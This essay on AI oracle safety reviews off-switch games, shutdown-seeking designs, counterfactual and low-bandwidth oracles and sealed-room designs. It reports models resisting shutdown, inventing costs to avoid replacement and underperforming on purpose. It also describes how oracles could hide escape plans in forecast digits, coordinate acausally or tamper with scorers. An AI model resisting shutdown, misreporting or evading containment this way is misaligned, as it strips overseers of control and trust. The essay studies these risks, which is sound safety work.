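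The result weakens if people make mistakes. Suppose frightened operators always shut down a harmful oracle but sometimes shut down a useful one too. Honesty still leaves them better off unless they shut down a useful oracle more than 56 percent of the time. But if the oracle assigns a 99 percent probability to being useful, that limit falls to about 5 percent. Above the limit, a machine designed only to help would hide the warning for the operators' own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They warn against just making the machine more uncertain, because a machine with no information about what people want cannot do anything useful.

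Their original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, whereas people consult an oracle because it knows things they do not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant knows which type of file-deleting program it has, but only the user knows which operating system she has. Always asking her permission yields an average payoff of 1, while running one type of program without asking and asking about the other yields 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals.

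They also prove that an assistant able to tell the human everything it has observed loses nothing by always leaving the decision to her. With limited communication, however, allowing one more message can make the best assistant defer less often. If the human ignores what the assistant's choices reveal, giving her more information can make both worse off, so a helpful assistant might prefer to keep her less informed. An oracle that shares its operators' goals therefore has good reason to be honest when it can explain itself fully and they can follow the explanation, but less reason when it can return only a bare number that may frighten them.

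### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI runs inside two nested software enclosures, with a shutdown button between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak and the outer one is as strong as possible. If the AI became capable enough to break out of the inner enclosure, it would press the button and shut down. For a system that only exchanges text, Conitzer suggests a public website that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it. An oracle able to manipulate its operators could then get one of them to open the page.

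Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, make a similar proposal and add that operators could offer access to the button in exchange for completed tasks. Soares and colleagues object that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious. For an oracle's honesty, however, it is the central problem. If the staff shut down machines that produce alarming forecasts, a shutdown-seeking oracle has an incentive to report a 99 percent risk for a healthy bank, and the staff might start a run by acting on that forecast.

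A designer could create the same incentive by accident. Goldstein and Robinson note that always-negative rewards correspond to seeking shutdown, and the penalty version of the scoring rule never gives a score above zero. The oracle loses an average of 0.21 on each later question, or 21 over 100 questions. Forecasting that the bank is certain to fail would lose it another 0.49, but it would still gain on average if that forecast raised the chance of shutdown by more than about 2.3 percentage points.

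Operators could remove the oracle's motive for frightening people by switching it off whenever it asked, but then it would do no work. Alternatively, they could reward accuracy with shutdowns. Once the outcome is known, an automatic system would switch the oracle off with a probability equal to the forecast's score, so an honest forecast would bring a 79 percent chance of shutdown and any other forecast a lower one. This works only if frightening the staff is not a quicker way to get shut down. For example, a forecast of 60 percent would raise the oracle's total chance of shutdown above 79 percent if it had more than a 30 percent chance of making the staff shut the oracle down at once and the honest forecast had none.

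Conitzer does not present the proposal as foolproof. His informal proof of safety assumes that designers foresee every dangerous ability, that abilities do not jump suddenly, that the AI presses the button, and that people then stop building stronger systems. The last assumption may be the least realistic, because the owners might restart the machine with a stronger inner enclosure after it switches itself off.

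### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on whether real models resist shutdown, which Thorstad describes in detail. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model received a message that using the command again would start a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

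An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction cut its resistance to 2 percent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models became more likely to resist when the researchers put the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's message.

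Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the behaviour to conflicting orders. In a similar set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately accepted shutdown in only 7 percent of 1,000 runs, under a strict definition that counted even a brief look around as resistance. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, it accepted in all 1,000. It still accepted when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. All three models also complied every time if the order came after they had finished the maths. That fits the calculation about the bank, in which shutdown matters only if it prevents the system from getting something it is still trying to get.

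A commenter on the Google DeepMind post replied that clear instructions may outweigh the model's reasoning that staying on is useful, and that nobody can write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. Another answered that a drive to finish the task at hand explains all the results, without any general drive to survive. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that clear instructions will work. Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that persisted despite instructions came from a single model, and that no run involved serious harm. *The Law of Stop* also cites a test that used realistic, harmless scenarios, in which the rate of resistance to shutdown was roughly 16 percent.

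These models could run commands, so they were agents rather than oracles. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour closer to an oracle's, because the models were asked only for advice. It gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company might replace one AI with another that had better test scores. Each model advised twice on the same figures, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Thirteen of the 23 reversed their advice in favour of their own role in more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4, 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the system in use, the biased models invented switching costs that they dismissed when they played the replacement.

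When the models judged the same scenarios as outsiders, their verdicts usually matched the advice they gave as the replacement, so the distortion arose mainly when they were cast as the system facing removal, though they may partly have been playing an assigned part. Qwen3-30B's bias fell from 76.6 to 67.9 percent when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and from 33.2 to 16.7 percent in the variant that reasons at length before answering. An oracle that sees its successor as a continuation of itself may therefore give more honest advice about its own replacement, though the same attachment could lead it to protect that successor later. A low bias rate also does not guarantee good advice. In a separate test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with weaker scores.

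Models can also underperform when good answers would count against them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on deceptive AI, describes a model with the goal of advancing mathematics that learned it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of a set of questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that condition, and its written reasoning stated that it needed to underperform. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers told a model that high scores on ordinary data-analysis questions would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. It underperformed on 43 percent of the questions. This rose to 96 percent after further training taught it that the test had real consequences and that high scores would be penalised.

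## Can an oracle be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer?

Operators affect an oracle's reward when they veto its answers or retire machines that alarm them. Scoring the oracle automatically and limiting its reward to one episode would remove those effects, but people's reactions to an answer could still change the outcome it is scored against. Suppose depositors hear the oracle's forecast for the bank, and a forecast of 80 percent would start a run that raised the chance of failure to 80 percent. That forecast would score 0.84 on average. The oracle would therefore do better by causing the run than by giving its honest forecast of 30 percent, which would score 0.79 on average if nobody panicked and 0.59 if it started the same run.

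Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. It earns reward only in randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer.

### One episode, step by step

1. The operators ask how likely the bank is to fail within a year, and the oracle writes its answer to sealed storage.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer, with a chance of, say, 1 percent. Erasure here means that no person ever reads the answer, whatever it contains.
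3. In the other 99 percent of episodes, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do the operators read the answer.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system keeps a copy of the answer and waits for the year to pass. It then checks a source chosen in advance to see whether the bank failed, and gives the oracle its score.

The oracle gains nothing from an answer that persuades people to release it. If people read the answer, the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero, and if the draw erases the answer, nobody reads it. The oracle still has a reason to answer well because it can't tell which episodes will count toward its reward. It therefore always gives the answer that would score best after an erasure, including when people read it.

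### Why the honest answer earns most

The oracle's average reward is again a product:

expected reward = chance of erasure × expected score if the answer is erased

The draw gives every answer the same chance of erasure, ε. Nobody reads an erased forecast, so the forecast cannot change the bank's chance of failure in those episodes, which we can call q. Under the squared-error rule, a forecast f then has

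expected reward = ε × [1 − q(1 − q) − (f − q)²]

This is the ordinary expected score multiplied by a constant, so the oracle again scores best by honestly reporting its estimate, in this case of q, the chance of failure given that nobody reads its answer. For quantities other than probabilities, the best answer is the expected value under the same condition. In the bank example, with ε at 1 percent, the honest forecast scores 0.0079 on average and a forecast of 80 percent scores 0.0054. Neither figure is affected by the bank run that a published forecast might start.

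The proof fails if the answer influences the draw. Suppose the staff could override the draw and send absurd-looking answers to be erased and scored, so that a forecast of 100 percent had a 3 percent chance of erasure instead of 1 percent. That forecast would earn 0.009 on average, more than an honest forecast would. The staff can safely throw away an answer after step 3, as long as nobody then scores it.

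The proof also fails if erased answers leak. If one erased forecast in ten reached depositors and started the run, the average chance of failure would be 35 percent, and the best forecast would move towards that figure. The draw must be unpredictable too, because an oracle that could foresee it would have no reason to be accurate in the episodes people read, where its reward would be zero whatever it said.

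### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a simulation in which an oracle forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the first company made a profit of 25, the second made 24, and so on down to zero. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70 percent of this baseline plus 60 percent of the forecast. The oracle, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, received a company's identity and learned only from erased episodes.

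For a company with a baseline of 6, the trained oracle predicts 6. If the forecast is erased, the company makes 6. If people read it, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. For a published forecast x to come true, it would have to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. Whether 6 or 10.5 serves readers better is a separate dispute.

The network's average squared error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones, because publication raises each profit 30 percent above the forecast. Under the simulation's rule, the error for published forecasts should level off at about 19 if every company comes up equally often.

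The experiment confirms that a network trained on unread answers learns to predict what happens when nobody reads them. It doesn't test whether the design restrains a manipulative system, because this network couldn't plan or persuade anyone.

### What operators can ask

The automatic system must be able to score an erased answer, which rules out many requests for advice unless the operators arrange a test. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle and gave an example of such a test. Suppose a funder must choose among a million research projects. It commits to funding two randomly chosen teams whenever an answer is erased, and to comparing their work after a year. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others. The funder must actually pay for these trials, because the quality of the answers it reads depends on how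 well the erased ones are scored.

One entrant suggested asking the oracle for the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period. If the answer was erased before anyone read it, a program would compare it with the posts people actually wrote. Another entrant proposed that operators who received no answer should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would have to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. Both suggestions turn an open-ended request into a prediction of what people will write, but they need a program that can compare long texts in a way the oracle can't exploit.

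Operators can ask several questions in one episode by adding the scores, but they need to choose the scoring rule carefully. Suppose the regulator asks which of three banks is most likely to fail, and how likely that is, when the true risks are 30, 10 and 1 percent. Under the ordinary rule, honest forecasts score 0.79, 0.91 and 0.99 on average, so the oracle would name the safest bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a family of rules that avoids this problem. In one of them, if f is the forecast probability of failure, the score is 2f − f² if the named bank fails and −f² if it survives. An honest forecast then scores the square of the true risk on average, so the oracle scores highest by naming the bank most likely to fail.

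Operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because that habit can spoil nearly all the answers they read, even if erasures are rare. Suppose the second oracle's answer, if published, would start a run that raised the risk to 80 percent, and that this answer also had a 1 percent chance of erasure. The first oracle's best forecast would then be 79.5 percent. It would give that forecast in every episode, including the 99 percent in which operators read its answer and never consult a second oracle.

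A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the design, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers would also go unread, so that operators could ask again. Armstrong replied that the oracle's answers would then all describe a world in which the draw had erased every one of them. Such a world is very improbable (if each answer had a 1 percent chance of erasure, the chance of ten erasures in a row would be one in 10²⁰), and its operators would probably act out of frustration. He preferred to make erasure rarer and forbid repeated questions.

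### Causal diagrams of the incentive

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, analysed the design with drawings in which arrows show what affects what. They proved that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to its reward. (They first delete any arrow that brings the system information it has no use for.)

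People read an ordinary oracle's answer, so the answer can affect the state of the world, which in turn affects the oracle's reward. The oracle therefore has both the ability to influence the world and a possible reason to do so. In the counterfactual design, the reward is always zero in episodes where people read the answer. The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't use the answer to influence the world in the episodes where it would have an incentive to.

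*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the ideal behind this procedure. The diagram has two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the unread copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world.

With random erasure, the incentive remains in the scored episodes, and only the sealed storage prevents the oracle from acting on it. A diagram reflects its author's assumptions about which arrows exist. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that a carefully chosen sequence of moves can make the *Super Mario* game environment run arbitrary code. An ordinary diagram of the game would leave out that connection.

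### Erasure only in the oracle's plans

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) proposed a version in which the operators read every answer. The system keeps two models. It builds the first from observations of the real world, where its answers appear on a screen. The second is a copy of the first, except that people always see a blank screen. The system works out which answer would best predict events in this second world and displays that answer in the real one.

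No answer has to go unread, and no machine has to wait for real outcomes before assigning rewards. But the system must predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, which it never observes. Holtman points out that random erasure solves this problem in the original design by occasionally producing the situation the oracle has to learn about. He suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question instead. For instance, the regulator's behaviour after a forecast of the wheat harvest should resemble its behaviour after no forecast about the bank.

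His design works only if engineers can edit the model the system uses to plan. An ordinary neural network has no obvious place to insert the blank screen, whereas operators could apply random erasure to any program that returns answers. The rule about second oracles also applies to his design, because people in the imagined world might respond to a blank screen by consulting another machine.

### A familiar training method in disguise

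Wei Dai (2019) argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the design amounts to a variant of supervised learning, the standard method of training a program on examples with known correct answers. An erased episode is a training example. The program makes a prediction, events reveal the correct answer without being influenced by that prediction, and a simple formula measures the error. Training continues while the oracle is in use, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes.

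The unusual part is the random selection of examples, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed as "counterfactual oversight". Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that developers normally collect examples, train a system and then release it. The examples may become outdated or contain coincidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, the system responds to a case first, and a random draw then decides whether that case becomes a training example. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave differently in training and in use. Christiano thought most applications didn't need anything this elaborate, but he wanted to know whether a nearly perfect solution existed for extreme ones.

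The guarantee applies only on average. Suppose an oracle gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 questions. If 1 percent of answers are erased at random, people have a 99 percent chance of reading the first catastrophic one. Even if it were erased, the automatic system would check only its accuracy, and an accurate answer can be dangerous.

### Rare rewards and slow learning

Commenters in the 2019 forum discussions worried that an oracle rewarded in only one episode out of a hundred would learn very slowly. If it needed 5,000 scored examples, the operators would have to ask 500,000 questions. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning, but the operators would then have fewer answers to read. A better solution is to train the oracle first on old questions whose outcomes are already known, then use random erasure to keep it up to date. Christiano notes in *human in the counterfactual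 loop*, which concerns systems that predict a human overseer's judgement, that many similar systems can share the same data, so each needs to collect less of its own.

A related objection is that the zeros can slow learning. An ideal reward-maximiser that understands the rules would not treat a zero in a published episode as evidence about its answer, but a program that learns by trial and error may treat it as a bad result. Suppose such a program compares the average rewards of two forecasts for the bank, 30 percent and 5 percent. If it counts the zeros, it needs more than six times as many episodes to tell with the same confidence which is better, because chance differences in how many zeros each forecast receives obscure the difference in accuracy. Skipping learning in published episodes fixes this without changing the best answer. The network in the 26-company experiment already worked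 this way.

An untrained oracle might also produce a dangerous answer by chance, and people would probably read it. Defenders replied that the odds of producing a persuasive escape message by chance are tiny, and that nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards one. This reply is convincing for random text and simple forecasts, but less so for an oracle that imitates human writing, since people sometimes write manipulative or dangerous things. Dai raised a related concern that an imperfect prediction of human behaviour might resemble a person with inhuman values. The design removes an incentive to give harmful answers but doesn't filter them out. Operators could at least keep every answer sealed until the oracle had finished its early training.

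### Can the automatic scorer be trusted?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Dai's post that the scorer is a physical machine. He argued that if the oracle is looking for ways to get a high score, keeping it from tampering with the scorer is much the same problem as keeping it in its box. Dai answered that storing a forecast in memory and comparing it with an independently recorded outcome gives the oracle far less to attack than a human reader does.

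Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in whichever direction reduces the error on the examples at hand. Christiano replied that it doesn't search for ways to tamper, and he thought the real question was what kind of system it produces. One possible result is an oracle that tries to predict accurately, and another is an oracle that tries to make the scorer display a high number. The two behave identically until tampering becomes possible, so nobody can tell them apart by their scores before then.

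Dai then noticed that even an oracle that cared only about accuracy could make the bank fail in order to be right, if it ever found a way out of its sealed storage. The designers would need an oracle that tries to be accurate while ignoring any power it has over the outcome, and Dai doubted that training would naturally produce something so odd. He thought Armstrong and O'Rourke's description of their designs as "both safe and useful" was wrong or misleading. He also pointed out that a hostile government or AI might later take control of the source from which the scorer learns the outcome. An oracle that foresaw this could earn more reward by giving answers that suited that government or AI.

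Turner's objection does not make the scorer useless. A simple comparison program is easier to secure than a regulator's office with a worried staff, and that may be enough for a system of modest ability. But Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle of unlimited intelligence, and their proof relies on the further assumption that the scorer is secure against it.

### Oracles that care about other episodes

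The proof also assumes that the oracle cares only about the current episode. A commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answered every question with the same escape message, confident that someone would eventually read it and release a system that could collect the maximum reward. Armstrong replied that the episode would end before anyone read the message. Asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would behave well, he said that designers choose the reward and can limit it to one episode.

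Whether training produces that limit depends on the method. Ofer, a commenter on Dai's post, described an algorithm that leaves a program alone when it succeeds and scrambles it when it fails. Over a long enough run, the surviving programs are those whose behaviour also leads to success in later episodes. He later withdrew the argument as it applied to common methods, after Dai observed that gradient descent would push a network away from sacrificing its present score for a future one. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode.

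Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, worried that an oracle that plans ahead within an episode might keep doing so past the end of it, because "care about the future" is a simpler rule than "care about the future until this episode ends". Dai replied that a forecaster that gives one answer per episode has no need to plan ahead. This is a reason to use the design for single forecasts rather than long conversations.

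### Cooperation between oracles

Confining each oracle to its own episode may still not be enough if several run at once. Armstrong's *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* describes how two counterfactual oracles could help each other without communicating. Suppose oracle A forecasts the bank's fate and oracle B forecasts a harvest, each with its own 1 percent draw. A earns reward only when its answer is erased, but in 99 percent of those episodes people read B's answer. If B's answer contained a plan that led people to build a hostile AI, that AI could make A's forecast come true, and A's answer could help B in the same way.

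Each oracle could hide its plan in the last digits of its forecast, if the format allowed enough digits. Under the squared-error rule, changing a forecast by less than 0.001 lowers the oracle's expected reward by less than a millionth of a point. Including a plan directly helps only the other oracle, so A has a reason to include one only if it expects B to reciprocate. Two similar oracles might each conclude that the other will reason as it does and make the same choice. Philosophers use the term "acausal trade" for such an exchange between parties who can't communicate. Armstrong does not claim that oracles would inevitably trade this way, since that depends on how they make decisions and what precautions people take.

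Armstrong later argued that building oracles to consider only the effects their answers cause fails as a precaution if another organisation's oracle has a different design. Suppose oracle A, built this way, can predict that, whatever it does, oracle B's answer will contain a plan for creating an AI. The resulting AI could arrange events so that A's forecast scored well only if A had included a plan too. A would then have an ordinary causal reason to include one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore recommends that an oracle ignore both non-causal influence and its effects on other agents.

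Under Armstrong's proposed remedy, the oracle first works out what the world would be like if it, and anything that reasons as it does, gave some fixed default answer. It then chooses its best answer, taking that world as given. B gains nothing by offering A a deal, because A doesn't take the offer into account. But this also means A may misjudge what B will really do.

A commenter on the same post argued that trouble could arise even without any bargaining. In the commenter's example, one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world that lacks itself but contains the other. Both could then output numbers that encode a hostile AI, because in each simulated world the other oracle's numbers have already led to that AI's creation, and the AI manipulates the markets or harvests to match the prediction. The commenter suggested that each oracle should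 assume that its own program returns a blank wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Another commenter replied that one oracle would not necessarily know about the other's blank.

The entrant who proposed messages to one's past self saw a similar danger in chains of predictions. Next week's message might quote an oracle's prediction of the following week's message, and so on. If a hostile AI eventually arose in the world where the answers went unread, it could write a message that passed back along the chain. Dai thought such an AI would have to spend effort in its own world to gain power in another. Operators can break the chain by not using any oracle after an erasure until the outcome of the erased question is known. Someone who asks one-week questions every day, with a 1 percent erasure rate, would then go without an oracle roughly one day in fifteen.

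These scenarios require oracles that can predict one another in great detail, and no experiment has shown anything like them. A fairly simple defence against the trade between A and B is to have all oracles whose questions overlap in time share a single random draw. Whenever A earned a reward, B's answer would also be unread, so B could do nothing for A. Sharing the draw would also stop separately run oracles from learning from the effects of one another's published forecasts, but everyone who runs such an oracle would have to take part.

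## Do short answers or fixed deadlines make an oracle safer?

Counterfactual oracles could hide plans in the last digits of their forecasts because random erasure doesn't limit what an answer contains. A low-bandwidth oracle has much less room to do this because it picks from a short list of answers that its operators wrote and judged safe in advance. The operators read the answer, act on it if they wish, and give the reward once they can see how good the choice was. The reward covers a single episode, so an oracle that cares only about this reward gains nothing from later events.

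### Choosing from a list

Armstrong described an early version in *Confirmed Selective Oracle* (2016) and later called it the verified selective design. In his example, an investor gives the oracle a list of 1,000 stocks and asks which will rise most over the coming year, and the oracle names one. A year later the investor types in that stock's rank. The oracle's only goal is to make this number as low as possible, so nobody has to define truth or accuracy.

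That goal is dangerous because the oracle could also get a low number by manipulating the person who types it. Armstrong therefore wants operators to confine the machine physically, answer no clarifying questions, observe it as little as possible and reset it completely between runs. They also need to check the list carefully for any answer that would lead people to release the oracle, because the oracle will choose that one.

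*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) gives two ways to turn a stock's rank into a reward for the oracle. The first gives 1 for the top stock, 0 for the bottom one and evenly spaced rewards in between. The second gives 1 divided by the rank. Suppose one stock reliably finishes 50th, while another finishes first a quarter of the time and 900th otherwise. Under the first rule, the steady stock earns the oracle 0.95 on average and the riskier stock earns it 0.33. Under the second, the steady stock earns 0.02 and the riskier one 0.25. The investor's choice of rule therefore affects how much risk the oracle's advice carries.

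People read this oracle's answer before the oracle earns its reward, so the answer can change the outcome. Armstrong's condition for a good question is that giving the answer must not change which answer is best. Suppose the regulator asks which of 32 banks is most likely to fail, and rewards the oracle if the bank it names does fail. Without an announcement, a weak bank has a 30 percent chance of failing and a sound one 5 percent. If being named would add 40 percentage points to either figure, the weak bank is still the best answer. But suppose the weak bank's depositors are insured and would ignore the announcement, while the sound bank's depositors would panic and raise its risk to 60 percent. The oracle is then more likely to earn its reward by naming the sound bank, which makes that bank more likely to fail.

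Armstrong trained a small neural network on a fictional market to illustrate the difference. The network had to name the most profitable of 14 companies drawn at random from 26. In one version, naming a company had no effect on its profit. In the other, half the companies gained 10 in profit if named, and the rest lost 10. For example, two companies might make 22 and 21 on average without being named. Naming the first would cut its profit to 12, while naming the second would raise its profit to 31, so the second is the right answer. The network was less accurate in this version, where the best choice follows a more complicated rule.

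### How short is short enough?

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries 5 bits, and one chosen from a list of 1,024 carries 10. Armstrong models a persuasive escape message as a secret key. An oracle earns the maximum reward if it gets the whole key to someone outside, but sending only part of it earns nothing. If the list is too short for an answer to carry the whole key, the oracle has no reason to try.

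Nobody knows how long such a key would be. Armstrong thinks it could be very short if the oracle can exploit a technical weakness in the box, or very long if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptics who each have a veto. The model also treats every shorter message as harmless, although one word can start a bank run. Operators therefore have to check what the answers mean as well as count them.

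*How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) proposes a way to permit a larger set of answers without inspecting each one. The operators draw the permitted set at random and ask for any good-enough answer within it. Suppose a problem has a million good-enough answers, ten of them dangerous, and the draw permits one answer in 10,000. About 100 good-enough answers remain, and the chance that any dangerous one is among them is about 0.1 percent. The method depends on dangerous answers being rare. If one good-enough answer in ten were dangerous, about ten of the remaining 100 would be dangerous.

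### Two safe halves of an unsafe answer

Operators with a long list of possible answers might try to split the question between two oracles. Suppose a regulator knows that one of 1,024 bank branches is hiding a fraud, and that an escape message takes 8 bits. An oracle that names the branch outputs 10 bits, enough for the message. The regulator therefore gives each branch a random ten-digit binary number and asks oracle A for the first five digits and oracle B for the last five. Each oracle then has only 32 possible answers, or 5 bits, which is too few to carry the message.

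But she can't send auditors anywhere until she has all ten digits, and she needs the audit to decide what reward to give. So neither oracle has been rewarded when she reads the second answer. If A gives the first four bits of the message and B gives the other four, she has read the whole message, and both can earn the maximum reward. They don't need to communicate, because B gains by completing a message that lacks only a few bits, and A can predict that B will do so.

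The regulator can solve this by dividing the question so that she can check the first half by itself. Suppose the branches belong to 32 regions of 32 branches each, and the fraud leaves a gap in its region's combined accounts. A names a region, the auditors check those accounts, and A receives its final reward. The regulator then asks B for the branch. A gains nothing by sending half a message, because its episode ends before B gives the other half. B has only 5 bits and no first half to complete. Armstrong's example has ten doors with ten more behind each, and a painted sign that confirms the right choice at the first stage.

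Checking still relies on each oracle caring only about its own episode. Suppose A earns 1 for the right region and 0 for a wrong one, and places a value of 0.01 on the benefit a leaked half-message gives later oracles. It will then name a misleading region only if, by its own estimate, doing so lowers its chance of being right by less than one percentage point. Armstrong recommends shorter lists and questions with one clear best answer, so that an oracle loses more than it gains by leaking information.

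A commenter on *Oracle paper* raised a problem that applies even to oracles that care about only one episode. An oracle might believe that similar oracles reason as it does. If it gives a subversive answer, it then has evidence that an earlier oracle probably did too, and that a free AI may release it before its own episode ends. The answer wouldn't cause the release, so an oracle that considers only what its answers cause would ignore this evidence.

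### Judging advice by comparison

Much useful advice can't be checked against a correct answer. A funder that asks an oracle which of 1,000 research projects will do best, and then funds only that one, has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong's method is to also fund a second project chosen at random, and to reward the oracle if the recommended project does better. The funder can decide what "better" means after seeing the finished work.

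A win-or-lose reward makes the oracle cautious. Suppose one project would beat a random rival 90 percent of the time by doing sound, unremarkable work. Another has a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough but would win only 30 percent of the time. The oracle recommends the first, even if the funder would pay for a chance at the breakthrough. A reward that grows with the margin of victory would correct this.

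The oracle also has a reason to choose whichever team will most impress the judges, which may not be the team doing the best research. Hiding the oracle's recommendation from the judges helps, and Dai included this precaution in one of his entries to *Contest*. The method costs a second grant for every answer, though the random project may also produce something useful.

### Can yes-or-no answers steer events?

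An oracle that can only say yes or no can, in principle, transmit any message if it is asked enough questions. A written plan can be encoded as a string of ones and zeros, and each answer supplies one of them. Such an oracle might answer honestly until people trusted it, then use its answers to lead them through a plan they couldn't see.

Spelling out a plan this way would be slow. A text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each takes 8,000 answers, or more than two years at ten questions a day. Someone would also have to decode it, which people are unlikely to do by accident. But a user could do so on purpose. He could ask for a program that would help him seize power, then ask whether its first bit is 1, whether its second is, and so on. Limiting an oracle to yes-or-no answers therefore does little to prevent misuse by a patient user.

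An oracle could also steer people who never decode a hidden message. Ten yes-or-no answers about policy select one of 1,024 courses of action. If people check most answers against events, the oracle loses reward for false ones, so it can steer with little loss only through questions that nobody will check or whose two answers look about equally good. A few such questions may be enough if the decisions are important. However, an oracle that cares only about the current question has no reason to carry out a plan across many questions. The argument therefore holds for an oracle that values later episodes, and shortening its answers only slows the steering.

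Even a one-bit answer can matter. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky imagines a debate in which one speaker limits an oracle to a few bits of output and fixes the time of each answer so that it can't signal by delaying. She then proposes asking it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Her opponent replies that the oracle might cooperate with AIs that don't exist yet and choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI.

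Her final design produces only proofs of mathematical statements that people choose in advance. A separate verifier checks each proof and outputs only 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Her opponent accepts that this might be safe but calls it useless, because safety researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they need. But she points out that the machine could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years, which would be valuable even if it didn't settle how to control AI.

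### An oracle with a deadline

A deadline limits when the oracle can benefit from people's reactions. In *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, Armstrong proposes confining an AI until a set time and rewarding it only for what happens before then. The operators switch it off at that time and read its output only afterwards. If its goals cover nothing after the deadline, it can't gain from anything its readers do. He suggests enforcing the limit with random erasure.

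The deadline suits problems that a machine can score quickly, such as a bridge design that a program tests in simulation. It doesn't suit the regulator's question, because the bank forecast can't be scored until the year is over. If the operators waited for the score before reading the forecast, they would already know whether the bank had failed.

Armstrong warns that watching the oracle before the deadline is unsafe. An operator who sees a half-finished design may stop the oracle or give it more time, and either decision could affect its reward. The oracle would then have a reason to influence the operator.

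Armstrong also found that this design fails if the oracle cares even slightly about later events. Suppose two versions of a bridge design earn the same score, but one includes a note that would persuade engineers to build another AI. An oracle with no interest in the future has no reason to prefer either version. If it values later events even a millionth as much as its score, it will include the note, because the note doesn't lower its score. The low-bandwidth oracle is more robust, since a misleading choice usually lowers its reward. Armstrong suggests limiting the length of the output, erasing the record of how the oracle worked, or changing the reward so that any manipulation lowers the score. In the bridge example, operators could accept only the measurements of each part.

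### The sealed room

A person can't score the time-limited oracle's work before the deadline without reading it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design that avoids this problem by sealing the reader in a room with the computer. In this design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an operator reads the system's text, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If he presses the button to leave, the system receives zero for every remaining step before the door opens, so nothing he does outside can affect the rewards from that episode.

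BoMAI compares possible models of the world and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses its actions so that it can learn from them, but it relies on the mentor less over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The sealed room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI's model of the world also has to reflect this. BoMAI might instead learn a model in which its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and the operator could be tricked into having someone change that number after he leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, this model fits past experience as well as the correct one does.

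The designers therefore reduce the starting probability of any model that needs a lot of memory to predict events during an episode. Each additional memory cell multiplies that probability by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, 20 more cells make the starting probability about a million times lower. A model in which the outside world affects the current reward should need extra cells, because it has to keep track of more than the room.

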